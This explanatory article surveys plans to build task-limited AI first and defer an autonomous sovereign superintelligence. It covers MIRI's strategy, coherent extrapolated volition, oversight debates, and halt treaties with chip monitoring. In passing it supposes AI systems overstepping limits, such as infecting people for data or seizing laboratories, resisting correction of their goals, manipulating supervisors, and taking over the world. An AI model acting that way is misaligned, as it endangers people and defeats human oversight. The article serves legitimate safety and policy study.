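# Building Task-Limited AI First and Deferring an Autonomous Superintelligence

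## What does it mean to build task-limited AI first and leave a sovereign for later?

Building task-limited AI first and deferring a sovereign is a two-stage strategy for developing very capable artificial intelligence. In the first stage, developers build systems that carry out bounded jobs and then wait for instructions, and people use those systems to remove the most urgent dangers of advanced AI. People decide only in the second stage whether to build a *sovereign*, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of broad, long-term goals. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly all of it.

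A task-limited AI takes requests that can be finished, such as "Design a vaccine for this virus." Once a working design exists, there is nothing left to do, and the person who made the request can judge the result. A sovereign instead has a standing goal, something like "Make the world go well," which is never finished. Someone has to settle what counts as going well, for whom and over what stretch of time, and nearly everything that happens anywhere affects whether the world is going well.

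Both requests need *alignment*, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. A misaligned AI that designs vaccines might infect unwitting people to get trial data faster. Preventing that is hard, but its designers at least know what they want. To build a sovereign, they would also have to describe a good future or a procedure for finding one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a procedure called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where their wishes agree.

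The word "sovereign" has another meaning in policy, where "AI sovereignty" is a country's control over its own AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* includes the examples of Chile and Taiwan, which invest in homegrown open-source models, and the United Kingdom, whose Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million in funding. A model under national control could be a sovereign in this report's sense or a simple chatbot.

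### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished four types of advanced AI. An *oracle* only answers questions. Faced with the virus, it returns a vaccine sequence and a manufacturing procedure, and people in a laboratory make the vaccine. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. It might order the reagents, run the laboratory's robots, deliver a tested vaccine and stop. A *sovereign*, as the EA Forum's *Sovereign AI* page defines it, acts autonomously in the world "in pursuit of potentially long-range objectives". If its goal were to make the world go well, it might produce the vaccine without being asked, before anyone had heard of the virus, or it might leave the virus alone because something else mattered more.

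Bostrom defined the *tool*, unlike the other types, by something it lacks. It is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". Holden Karnofsky, who championed the idea in 2012, had Google Maps in mind. *Superintelligence 16*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces his account. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given their data. The agent then executes that action, whereas the tool displays it, with its likely consequences, for a person to use or ignore. A vaccine tool would rank ten thousand candidate molecules by predicted immune response and show the ranking. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and so could run even an AGI in "tool mode". Bostrom was less sure that this removes the danger, since a sufficiently powerful search for the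 best-scoring answer behaves much like the pursuit of a goal. For example, the top-ranked molecule may score well for reasons the tool's users would reject.

The other boundaries are no firmer. *Superintelligence 15*, the same reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes the line between genies and sovereigns as a fine one and adds that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, a genie whose command is "make the world go well" is effectively a sovereign. A sovereign that describes each plan and waits for approval is close to a genie, and an oracle can answer the question "what program would act as a genie?" So the types differ in how people try to keep control of them, not in the power they could ultimately reach.

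Oracles look like the safest of the four, but Yudkowsky objected long ago that answering hard questions already takes goals, because the system must choose what to investigate and which of countless possible answers to produce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more formally that a system can in principle be highly capable without being an agent, but that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is still one. Because it acts only through text, it has a narrower channel and less control than a robot would have. The vaccine oracle never touches a test tube, but if the laboratory follows its instructions exactly, there is little difference between answering and acting.

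The reading-group notes offer a more useful way to classify AI systems, by how goal-directed they are and how much say people keep in what they do. A genie and a sovereign may both be strongly goal-directed, but people have more oversight of the genie. A sovereign in this sense need not be powerful, and even a modest office program that did its job without instructions would count. Two-stage plans concern superintelligent sovereigns, so "sovereign" means that kind from here on.

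The degree of human oversight also determines how much long-term thinking is left to the AI. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, equates such an AI with Bostrom's genie. In the discussion beneath it, a defender of genies leaves the long-range forecasting to people, who judge that ending a virus serves humanity's future, while the AI only has to end the virus. A critic proposed a variant that occasionally telephones a human and otherwise predicts what the human would have ordered, arguing that a genie soon becomes unworkable if it needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. The defender replied that predicting people well enough is probably much harder than having a cautious genie make a burrito. Whoever is right about the difficulty, a human whom the AI almost never consults is supervising very little, and a genie can become much more like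 a sovereign this way while still being called a genie.

### What "bounded" can mean

People call an AI "limited" or "bounded" for at least three reasons, and a system can have one of the limits without the others.

A *bounded goal* is one that a limited amount of effort can complete. If an AI scores the world by the number of people vaccinated, its goal is unbounded, because every extra dose raises the score. Suppose instead that the score is 1 if a working design exists and 0 if not. An AI that maximises its expected score will then maximise the probability *p* that the design works, and it can always raise *p* a little more, from 0.99 to 0.999 with another thousand experiments, then further by taking control of another hundred laboratories. Capping the score is therefore not enough to make the goal bounded. Arbital's definition of a task requires that limited effort and resources be enough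 to accomplish it, and that further effort not keep making the outcome more preferable. For the same reason, its entry lists "mild optimization", in which an AI told to paint one car pink does so and then stops, as an open problem.

An obedient AI is not necessarily task-limited either. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a 2024 essay, proposes an AI whose central goal is to do what its human principal tells it to. Each instruction may be small, but the goal of following instructions lasts as long as there is someone to give them. The essay favours this design over a sovereign, but concedes that an extreme version might take over the world so that it could carry out every future command.

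*Bounded capability* is a limit on what the system is able to do. Arbital points out that a task AI needs only enough power for its tasks, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The limit can be selective. One proposal, the behaviourist genie, would understand the material world very well but have little or no ability to model human minds. A vaccine designer like this would be brilliant at protein chemistry but bad at working out how to manipulate its supervisors.

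*Bounded access* or authority limits what the system can reach and what it may do without asking. The simplest case is an AI kept in a "box", connected to the world only by a channel for answers. One participant in the tool discussion imagined an AI with a fixed energy allowance for each problem and a meter on its power line that trips a circuit breaker when the allowance runs out. A system can also have wide access but narrow authority, as when the vaccine designer controls the laboratory robots but needs a signature before each synthesis.

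| System | Goal | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence with an order for one vaccine, an open internet connection and its own laboratories | Bounded | Unbounded | Wide |
| Modest trading program that runs all year to maximise profit | Open-ended | Bounded | Wide within its market |
| Boxed superintelligence that aims to make the world go well and can only print text | Open-ended | Unbounded | Narrow |
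| Route planner on a telephone | Bounded | Bounded | Narrow |
| Sovereign | Open-ended | Unbounded | Wide |

The systems in the first three rows could fail in different ways. The first is safe only if its goal is bounded, since nothing else would stop the AI from commandeering every laboratory to be surer of its vaccine. The trading program is tolerable because it is weak, and an upgrade could make it dangerous even if its goal stayed the same. The boxed system is only as safe as the people who read its output. Calling an AI "limited" is therefore not very informative without specifying the kind of limit, and a first-stage system would probably need more than one.

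### The steps of a two-stage plan

The published plans vary, but most of them follow roughly this order.

1. Developers build a limited system that is still capable enough for the job. The step fails if the limits do not hold. It also fails if they hold and leave the system too weak, or if someone else finishes a sovereign first.

2. People use the system to end the *acute risk period*, the time in which someone could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) with advanced AI before anyone can prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, used the phrase in its strategy of that year, which *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) presents. A vaccine would not be enough here, because curing a disease leaves every reckless AI project where it was. The task has to change that,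 and the literature calls an action on this scale a pivotal act. The danger is that such a task needs nearly as much power as a sovereign would have. Some plans replace the task with an agreed halt to AI development, which needs less from AI and a great deal more from governments.

3. The people in charge hold the situation stable. This begins the *interim period*, the time between the securing of the world and any launch of a sovereign. Holding means stopping others from building dangerous systems and also resisting the temptation to misuse one's own. Arbital sees moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of task AI: a sovereign tempts its makers chiefly during development, but a task AI tempts its users every day that they use it. The stability may not last either. *A path to human autonomy* compares delay to a saddle point, a balance that any push upsets, and warns against counting on more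 than a handful of years.

4. Humanity reflects and does research. The research concerns how to align a sovereign reliably. The reflection, which in its most ambitious form goes by the name of the long reflection, concerns what future people want at all. Both may stall. People may also lean on AI advisers whose errors they cannot see. The reading-group notes give a reason to expect this: an AI that misunderstands someone's values, and does not know how it misunderstands them, cannot point out the features of a plan that the person would hate.

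5. Someone decides. That takes an *exit condition*, meaning a test that must come out positive before the plan moves on, and a body with the standing to apply it. Without the test the decision is a guess. If those in charge are rivals, one faction may press for an early launch to keep the others from shaping the sovereign.

6. The sovereign is launched, or those in charge decline. A launch is probably final, since a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals is unlikely to let people revise them. Declining leaves the choice open for a later generation, at the price of keeping up the watch from step 3.

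*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that MIRI's own eight-step list describes what the organisation would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. Some readers had taken the list for MIRI's work plan. The note also corrects a misreading of "minimal aligned AGI", MIRI's term for the first-stage system. "Minimal" means that the system should have only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period, not that developers can do the bare minimum of alignment work.

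### Until a condition, without a date, or never

"Later" can mean three things. The first is that people defer building the sovereign until some condition holds. The policy essay Keep the Future Human applies this type of mechanism to computing power. An international agency would cap the computation that anyone may use to train or run AI, and could raise the cap if it judged that safe, for example because of provable guarantees. Such a condition gives researchers a goal, but impatient people can argue for weakening it.

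The second version sets no date and no test. *Instruction-following AGI* comes close to it, proposing to make the obvious near-term improvements and work out the far future along the way. This avoids committing anyone now to a standard that may turn out to be foolish. But nobody can tell whether such a plan is on course, or whether the people following it have quietly given up on the second stage.

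The third version is never to build a sovereign. The title of *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) states the principle for AI in general. This version still allows a great deal of progress, because limited systems could go on designing vaccines indefinitely. It therefore differs from a permanent halt to technology, which *A path to human autonomy* rejects because it would sacrifice much of the good the future could hold.

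One version of deferral can turn into another. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that people should refrain from building human-level or stronger machines unless someone can show them to be reliably stable and obedient. But Bess also doubts that anyone will ever be able to guarantee this in advance, and a condition that nobody can meet amounts to never building them. Bess would welcome the collective wisdom to keep postponing, but sees little reason in the historical record to count on it. Without that wisdom, even a permanent deferral would in practice last only until someone broke ranks.

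For the first years, supporters of all three versions could build the same limited systems and guard against the same rivals. Their disagreement would show up in what they funded and which institutions they set up for the interim. At that point it matters less than a question they share, which is whether a limited AI, or a halt, can end the acute risk period without anyone first acquiring the power of a sovereign. If it can, the next question is who holds the power that secured the world in the meantime, and what keeps them from abusing or losing it. Whether the second stage ever comes depends a good deal on the answer, because the people holding that power will also be able to launch a sovereign or block it.

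## Where did the two-stage plan come from, and what is the argument for it?

MIRI published its two-stage plan in 2017, but its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had started with a one-stage plan. He set up the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he looked into the problem, and then aimed for a "Friendly AI", which would benefit people because its makers had designed it to.

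Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He thought such measures might work very well for a while but would fail once the AI passed the human level, which a self-improving AI might do quickly. He also assumed, to be cautious, that nobody could hold an AI back by force. The book's table of contents marks both regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to develop a technology) with a minus sign. Yudkowsky had therefore rejected both limited AI and a halt, the two possible bases for a first stage. His objection to limits is weaker against a two-stage plan, where they only need to hold until the acute risk period is over.

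### What the sovereign was supposed to do

Yudkowsky still had to decide what a Friendly AI should aim for, and he explained his answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

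Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the same idea to all of humanity and corrects for more than missing facts. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts where those wishes agree. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. Stopping the AI from doing something should also take much less agreement than making it do something. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

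Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting procedure that could replace itself. The AI would determine what humanity wants a superintelligence to be, and then become that. The programmers would only have to make the starting procedure good enough to find a better one, without getting the final answer right themselves.

In the plan around CEV, a project would raise money, gather people, solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one. The programmers might spend years refining the starting procedure, but the plan had no interim period, so they would do it while the danger lasted.

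### When MIRI changed course

People who followed MIRI at the time disagree about how far it ever adopted this plan and when it gave the plan up. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) described MIRI's strategy of about 2013 as building "a world-altering Friendly AI". Dai, who had argued against the strategy since 2004, called it either pointless or reckless, because a small team could never be confident enough to launch. Dai originally wrote that the AI was meant to take over the world, but changed the wording after others objected.

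In the discussion under the essay, one participant remembered MIRI intentionally changing its goal around 2016, but wasn't sure of the date. MIRI had been trying to design a sovereign that would carry out CEV, and switched to trying to design a minimal AI for science and engineering. This AI would stabilise the world until a team, probably of uploaded people (detailed computer models of particular brains), could solve the full problem. Another participant put the change in 2014 or 2015, but based this on a report generated by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence.

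One participant, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, disputed the premise and remembered a strategy of making technical progress, building up a research field and improving the judgement of key decision-makers. The participant argued that advising whoever builds powerful AI on how to use it is very different from planning to build it oneself. But Dai cites a passage saying that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the Friendly AI. Another participant recalled private discussions at MIRI of pivotal acts such as melting all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Dai guesses that people at MIRI had different intentions and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to help build such an AI himself, which would explain most of the conflicting memories.

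MIRI never properly explained why it switched, as a reader complained under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) listed task-directed AGI and ways of limiting its scope as topics for future write-ups. When later asked about its unpublished strategic thinking, MIRI said it had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. Dai thinks the main reason for the switch was new evidence that alignment was technically hard. The published material fits this, since most of the argument for task AI is about difficulty.

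### Why a task AI might be easier

Arbital, Yudkowsky's reference site, lists four advantages of a task AI over a sovereign. All of them come with conditions.

A task AI can consult its users before and during the job. If a vaccine designer cannot tell whether its instructions allow a trial on primates, it can stop and ask. This only works if the system recognises the ambiguity, and the worst mistakes may come from cases it classes as clear.

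A task-limited AI's power can also stay at the level its tasks need, if someone solves the problem of keeping it there. Its tasks end, so people can look at the result before giving another order. As section 1 explained, for the tasks to end, the AI needs a goal that does not reward endless extra effort.

The last advantage is that nobody has to describe everything that matters. "Cure cancer" still needs a description that rules out killing the patients and other bad side effects, which is hard but probably much easier than describing all of human value. This advantage depends on the users thinking of a task that is both safe to describe and important enough to change the world's situation. Arbital describes the overall gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

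Yudkowsky was not certain of this. In the comments on the same entry, he gave a probability of more than 50 per cent that a sovereign is much harder to build than a task AI, and that it is much harder to know one has succeeded. But he thought it possible that almost all the difficulty lies in problems that both designs share, such as getting an AI to do anything one specifies and keeping its goals stable as it changes itself. In that case, going from a task AI to a sovereign might add only 1 per cent to the difficulty. A two-stage plan would then still give people time to think about what they want, but would do little to make the first AI safer.

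He also advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because someone who starts with task AI may drop important problems too early. He suggested listing everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then checking which of those problems a particular task AI makes easier. This makes MIRI's intentions harder to determine, since someone who constantly discussed sovereigns might have been using them as a test case.

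The argument against starting with a sovereign is clearest in the case of CEV. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV has the usual problems of an autonomous, open-ended mission and several of its own. Its goal is recursive, and terms such as "know more" or "extrapolate a human" involve many value judgements. Developers might have to build an AI that learns goals, teach it to do what people mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. All of these steps would have to work the first time, and the resulting setup would last only until the AI rewrote itself.

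In 2023 Yudkowsky added an example of how a reasonable-looking detail could lead to disaster. Bostrom had proposed resolving moral disagreements through an imaginary parliament, whose members bargain from a starting point where one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would give up the whole future to avoid one. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could miss this, perhaps including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that people at today's level of intelligence probably shouldn't try, even after long deliberation.

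CEV still had a role in the two-stage plan. Arbital recommends it as something everyone in a project could agree in advance to try with their second AI. People who disagree about what is good may both accept a procedure for finding out, especially before they know the answer. Agreeing on this early gives them less reason to fight over the first AI.

### MIRI's chain of 2017

MIRI (2017) developed its plan by working backwards from the outcome it wanted. It asked what the most likely way of reaching that outcome was, then asked the same question about each answer until it arrived at something people could do now. Each step in the resulting plan depends on the one before it.

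1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out the best future it can, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little about this future with confidence, so anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. **A stable period.** People need time to improve their judgement and to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
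3. **An end to the acute risk period.** MIRI expected irreversible decisions under strong time pressure to go catastrophically badly, so the immediate danger has to be dealt with first.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** MIRI thought that several future technologies could end the danger, but did not name them.
5. **Technological development by task-directed AGI.** MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. If early AGI could be used safely at all, a project could use it to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks that would be enough.
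6. **A minimal aligned AGI.** Every extra capability adds to the difficulty of alignment, so developers should build only what ending the danger requires.
7. **A lead and an understanding of the system.** A responsible project needs to be far enough ahead to spend a lot of time on safety. Its developers also need to know which problems each part of the system is working on.
8. **Designs that are easy to align.** Leading developers have to choose such designs early, because MIRI expected that aligning most other kinds of AGI afterwards would take years.

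The first three links contain the basic argument for having two stages. If people do not know what future they want, and cannot find out while they are in danger, they should end the danger before deciding. Someone can accept this without accepting any of MIRI's views on how to build AI. The other five links describe one way of ending the danger and are much more doubtful.

As section 1 noted, the chain assumes a good outcome, so the route it describes could still be very improbable. For example, if each of the last five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time.

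The lead is an especially demanding condition. MIRI wanted a project with strong security, closely held research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a strong focus on alignment, and did not believe any existing project met all these criteria. In the discussion under *Two clarifications*, MIRI explained that "trustworthy command" meant, among other things, that non-technical leaders could not stop the technical leaders from deleting the code or abandoning the project. The commitment to the common good included moral humility, so that the project would not rush to implement every idea its members liked.

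MIRI wanted the minimal AGI of link 6 to fail safely even if it turned out much smarter than its developers had intended, so it is not "minimally aligned", the misreading described in section 1. One reader asked about building a system with a known flaw and keeping it too small for the flaw to matter. MIRI replied that a project that relied heavily on this for its first AGI would probably be in a really bad state. It would rather have a system that never searches for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved than one that searches and fails because it lacks the hardware. So although the plan had changed since 2001, Yudkowsky still distrusted safety through limited intelligence.

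### Five ways AI safety could succeed

Moving from sovereign to task AI made some things easier and others harder. Dai compared five "success stories", or scenarios in which safety research leads to a good outcome.

In the *sovereign singleton* story, an autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and improves it according to human values. A *pivotal tool* performs one decisive act and then waits for instructions. A *corrigible contender* acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AIs for resources and influence. An *interim quality-of-life improver* is a fairly safe, limited AI that does things like cure diseases while the major powers hold back more dangerous development. A *research assistant* helps a leading project extend its lead. The ratings are Dai's own judgements.

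| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How independently the AI acts | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Dependence on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability advantage needed over competitors | High | High | None | None | Low |
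| Can afford to lose capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Access limited to a few people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

"Human safety" is about whether people would keep their good judgement when AI gives them sudden power, irresistible new options, or arguments that are persuasive but wrong. One reader doubted that a pivotal tool relies so heavily on human safety, imagining that competent, cautious people would use it for an act or series of acts that ruled such problems out. Another commenter replied that assuming competent, cautious users makes a failure of judgement less likely but leaves the plan just as dependent on their judgement. The moral hazard of task AI is part of this dependence on human judgement.

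MIRI's new plan moved from the first column to the second. This reduces the difficulty of the safety problems from very high to medium, but raises dependence on human safety from low to high. The advantage needed over competitors remains high.

MIRI's 2017 plan was to build a pivotal tool first and a sovereign singleton later, perhaps much later. The first stage can also be an interim quality-of-life improver, with a halt to dangerous AI replacing the pivotal act. Rohin Shah, whom Dai credits with the idea of the interim improver, described a similar second stage. If people still want an autonomous AI, they can work out their values over a period of reflection, solve the remaining alignment problem and then build it.

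A research assistant can lead into any of the other stories, but does not secure the world by itself. The corrigible contender fits the two-stage plan least well, because it competes with dangerous AIs instead of preventing them. Its users could put off building a sovereign, but their rivals might build one anyway. A corrigible AI with no rivals could support the plan. Dai mentions this "corrigible singleton" but left it out of his table for lack of space.

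### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano preferred something close to the corrigible contender, and argued in the comments on Arbital that a task AI is the wrong compromise. As section 1 described, he would have an AI predict most of its user's orders instead of asking for them. Constant instruction seemed unworkable to him partly because a person may need advice from other AI systems to decide well, and those systems need human decisions of their own, and so on. The extra human effort could therefore grow exponentially, which is much worse than a fixed hundredfold increase.

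Christiano also thought that all this effort adds very little safety. Suppose a genie is safe when humans are involved, and most of its consultations are replaced with predictions of what the human would have said. The new system can only fail catastrophically if the original genie would have, or if a prediction is wrong. Christiano expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since an AI that slightly misjudges its user would do something regrettable for a while rather than pursue alien goals. For example, he was confident that the system would not expect him to order something that would predictably kill him, and that it could get this right without a complete account of human values. He set aside the worry that the AI might make bizarre predictions because it thought it was in a simulation.

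Yudkowsky agreed that a genie with reliable, complete predictions of its user's orders could probably be converted like this, and with less work than it took to build the genie. But he did not think the genies people should build would be able to predict their users that well at the most critical moments. Suppose a human can see into ten barrels and the AI cannot. After learning that the first nine hold red balls, the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's data, but the human can easily see that it is wrong. The AI could make the same kind of mistake about a new moral question.

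Small errors can also add up. Imagine that in each round there is a 1 per cent chance that the supervisor would say something that prevents a disaster. The best guess for each round is that the supervisor says nothing, so an AI that always acts on its best guess never gets the warning. Over 100 rounds, a real supervisor would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of giving it at least once. An AI that sampled from the supervisor's likely replies would avoid this problem, but only if its estimate of 1 per cent was about right.

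Yudkowsky's deeper worry was that a powerful system searching for plans its user would approve may find one that would kill the user, who approves it by mistake. The cautious burrito-maker of section 1 would instead try to avoid needless side effects and would report any large ones it expected so that its user could check them.

Christiano has to assume that an AI can learn what people would strongly object to, and that its remaining errors won't be catastrophic. Yudkowsky has to assume that "low impact" is much easier to specify than "good", and that a slow, heavily supervised AI can still do enough. That last assumption is easier to accept if the leading project is far ahead. A commenter on Dai's essay recalled that people at MIRI expected a much larger jump in capability than Christiano did, so that a limited AGI could be far less efficient than possible and still succeed. If several projects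 are close together, Christiano's point about the handicap is much stronger. A few decisive tasks might still be manageable with constant human instruction, but running a large part of the economy that way would not be.

### From task AI to a halt

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their own approach to the first stage. In 2020 they said the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 the organisation made policy its main objective and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. It has since drafted a treaty.

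MIRI made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because after the release of ChatGPT the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. One commenter on Dai's essay remembered a similar argument for the original Friendly AI plan, that it was very bad but the alternatives were worse. If that is the argument, listing a plan's flaws can't refute it without comparing the plan to an alternative.

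A halt replaces the last five links of the 2017 chain and keeps the first three. People still end the danger, gain time and only then decide about the long-run future. The halt is also closer to what Dai suggested in 2004, when he wanted the institute to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and explore making humans more intelligent. By 2023 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence and should leave the problem to enhanced humans. MIRI did not give up on the second stage, though, and said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

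## What do the phased plans of 2024 to 2026 propose?

Others reached a view similar to MIRI's, that governments would have to stop dangerous AI before anyone could decide about the long run. ControlAI, a campaign group, published a plan in 2024 to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed closing off one kind of AI and keeping the rest. MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty. In Superintelligence Strategy (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the tools to slow development if that became necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slowing development instead of halting it.

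Each proposal contains something like a first stage. They differ mostly in what they would stop and who would check, and only some explain how the first stage would end.

### What would stop and what could continue

ControlAI sets out three phases in *A Narrow Path*. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should introduce immediately to prevent the development of AI that people do not control. ControlAI expects these measures, if governments carry them out correctly, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, because national controls could collapse if states became rivals or if some government or private group developed dangerous AI on its own. Phase 2, Flourishing, starts once these institutions are stable. People would then work on AI that could transform society while staying under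 human control.

The 20-year halt makes more sense given ControlAI's forecast. In the podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the interviewer cites the plan's estimate that AGI or something more advanced could arrive within three to 15 years. A 20-year halt would outlast that whole range, whereas a five-year halt might end before such a system arrived. Miotti, who speaks for ControlAI, wants people to keep AI as a tool that empowers them and supports economic growth, "but not as a successor species". He also doesn't want an entity that is more powerful than people and overpowers them. A sovereign would be more powerful than everyone, so Phase 2 looks more like an extended first stage with better tools than like MIRI's second stage.

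In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised by March 2025), Aguirre proposes that humanity close the "gates" to AI systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He considers a system least problematic if it clearly lacks some of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it isn't general or especially capable. A small language model is general but weak and not autonomous. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. By this standard, people could build a highly capable vaccine designer, but not a system that takes on any scientific project and runs it for months by itself.

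Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes holding AI's general capability at roughly the human level. He thinks this would leave room for an enormous industry, with benefits from medicine to consumer products, and would need less international cooperation than people might expect. He cites as precedents the limits governments have placed on nuclear technology, weapons in space and human bioengineering. These precedents are mixed, since several states acquired nuclear weapons despite the limits.

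*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes limiting the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI. The researchers would prefer to limit what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations.

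These ceilings are below what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A new model could use only a quarter or a fifth as many. Better training methods would make models at the ceiling more capable over time, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. People could go on using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling. Developers could therefore build a large model for designing vaccines, but they would need permission.

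The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that is superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, so if someone trains an AI in breach of the limits and without authorisation, the other parties presume that the aim is superintelligence. This avoids years of argument about a developer's intentions, but it treats some harmless projects as existential threats.

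### How anyone would know

A limit on training works only if other countries can detect the training. Scher and colleagues propose doing this mainly by tracking chips, because frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and then track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

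The draft bases this allowance on how long a secret training run would take. By its measure, one H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running nonstop at full speed, they would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. But they would pass 10²², where the duty to report begins, in about a week, and could reach the 10²³ ceiling for existing models in about ten weeks. An owner of 16 chips could therefore break the reporting rule without coming under chip monitoring, so the draft needs other ways to catch such violations.

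One proposal is to keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they are employed and place auditors in organisations that once did AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers developing a new type of AI on ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

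The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. For any training run that needs approval, inspectors from both countries would be present at the facility, and either could refuse. If someone had credible information about a secret site, the Council could order an inspection by consensus, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. As drafted, the consensus rule would let either founding member block an inspection of its own territory.

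As a safeguard, the plan would have the technical body share all its information with the United States and China, and each would keep using its own intelligence services to check on the other. This is realistic, since neither government would trust an international agency with its survival. It also means that the treaty would work only as well as the American and Chinese intelligence services do.

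The Superintelligence Strategy relies on these intelligence services much more directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states can sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens them, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. Alongside this deterrence, they propose that states keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from rogue actors and use AI to strengthen their own economies and militaries.

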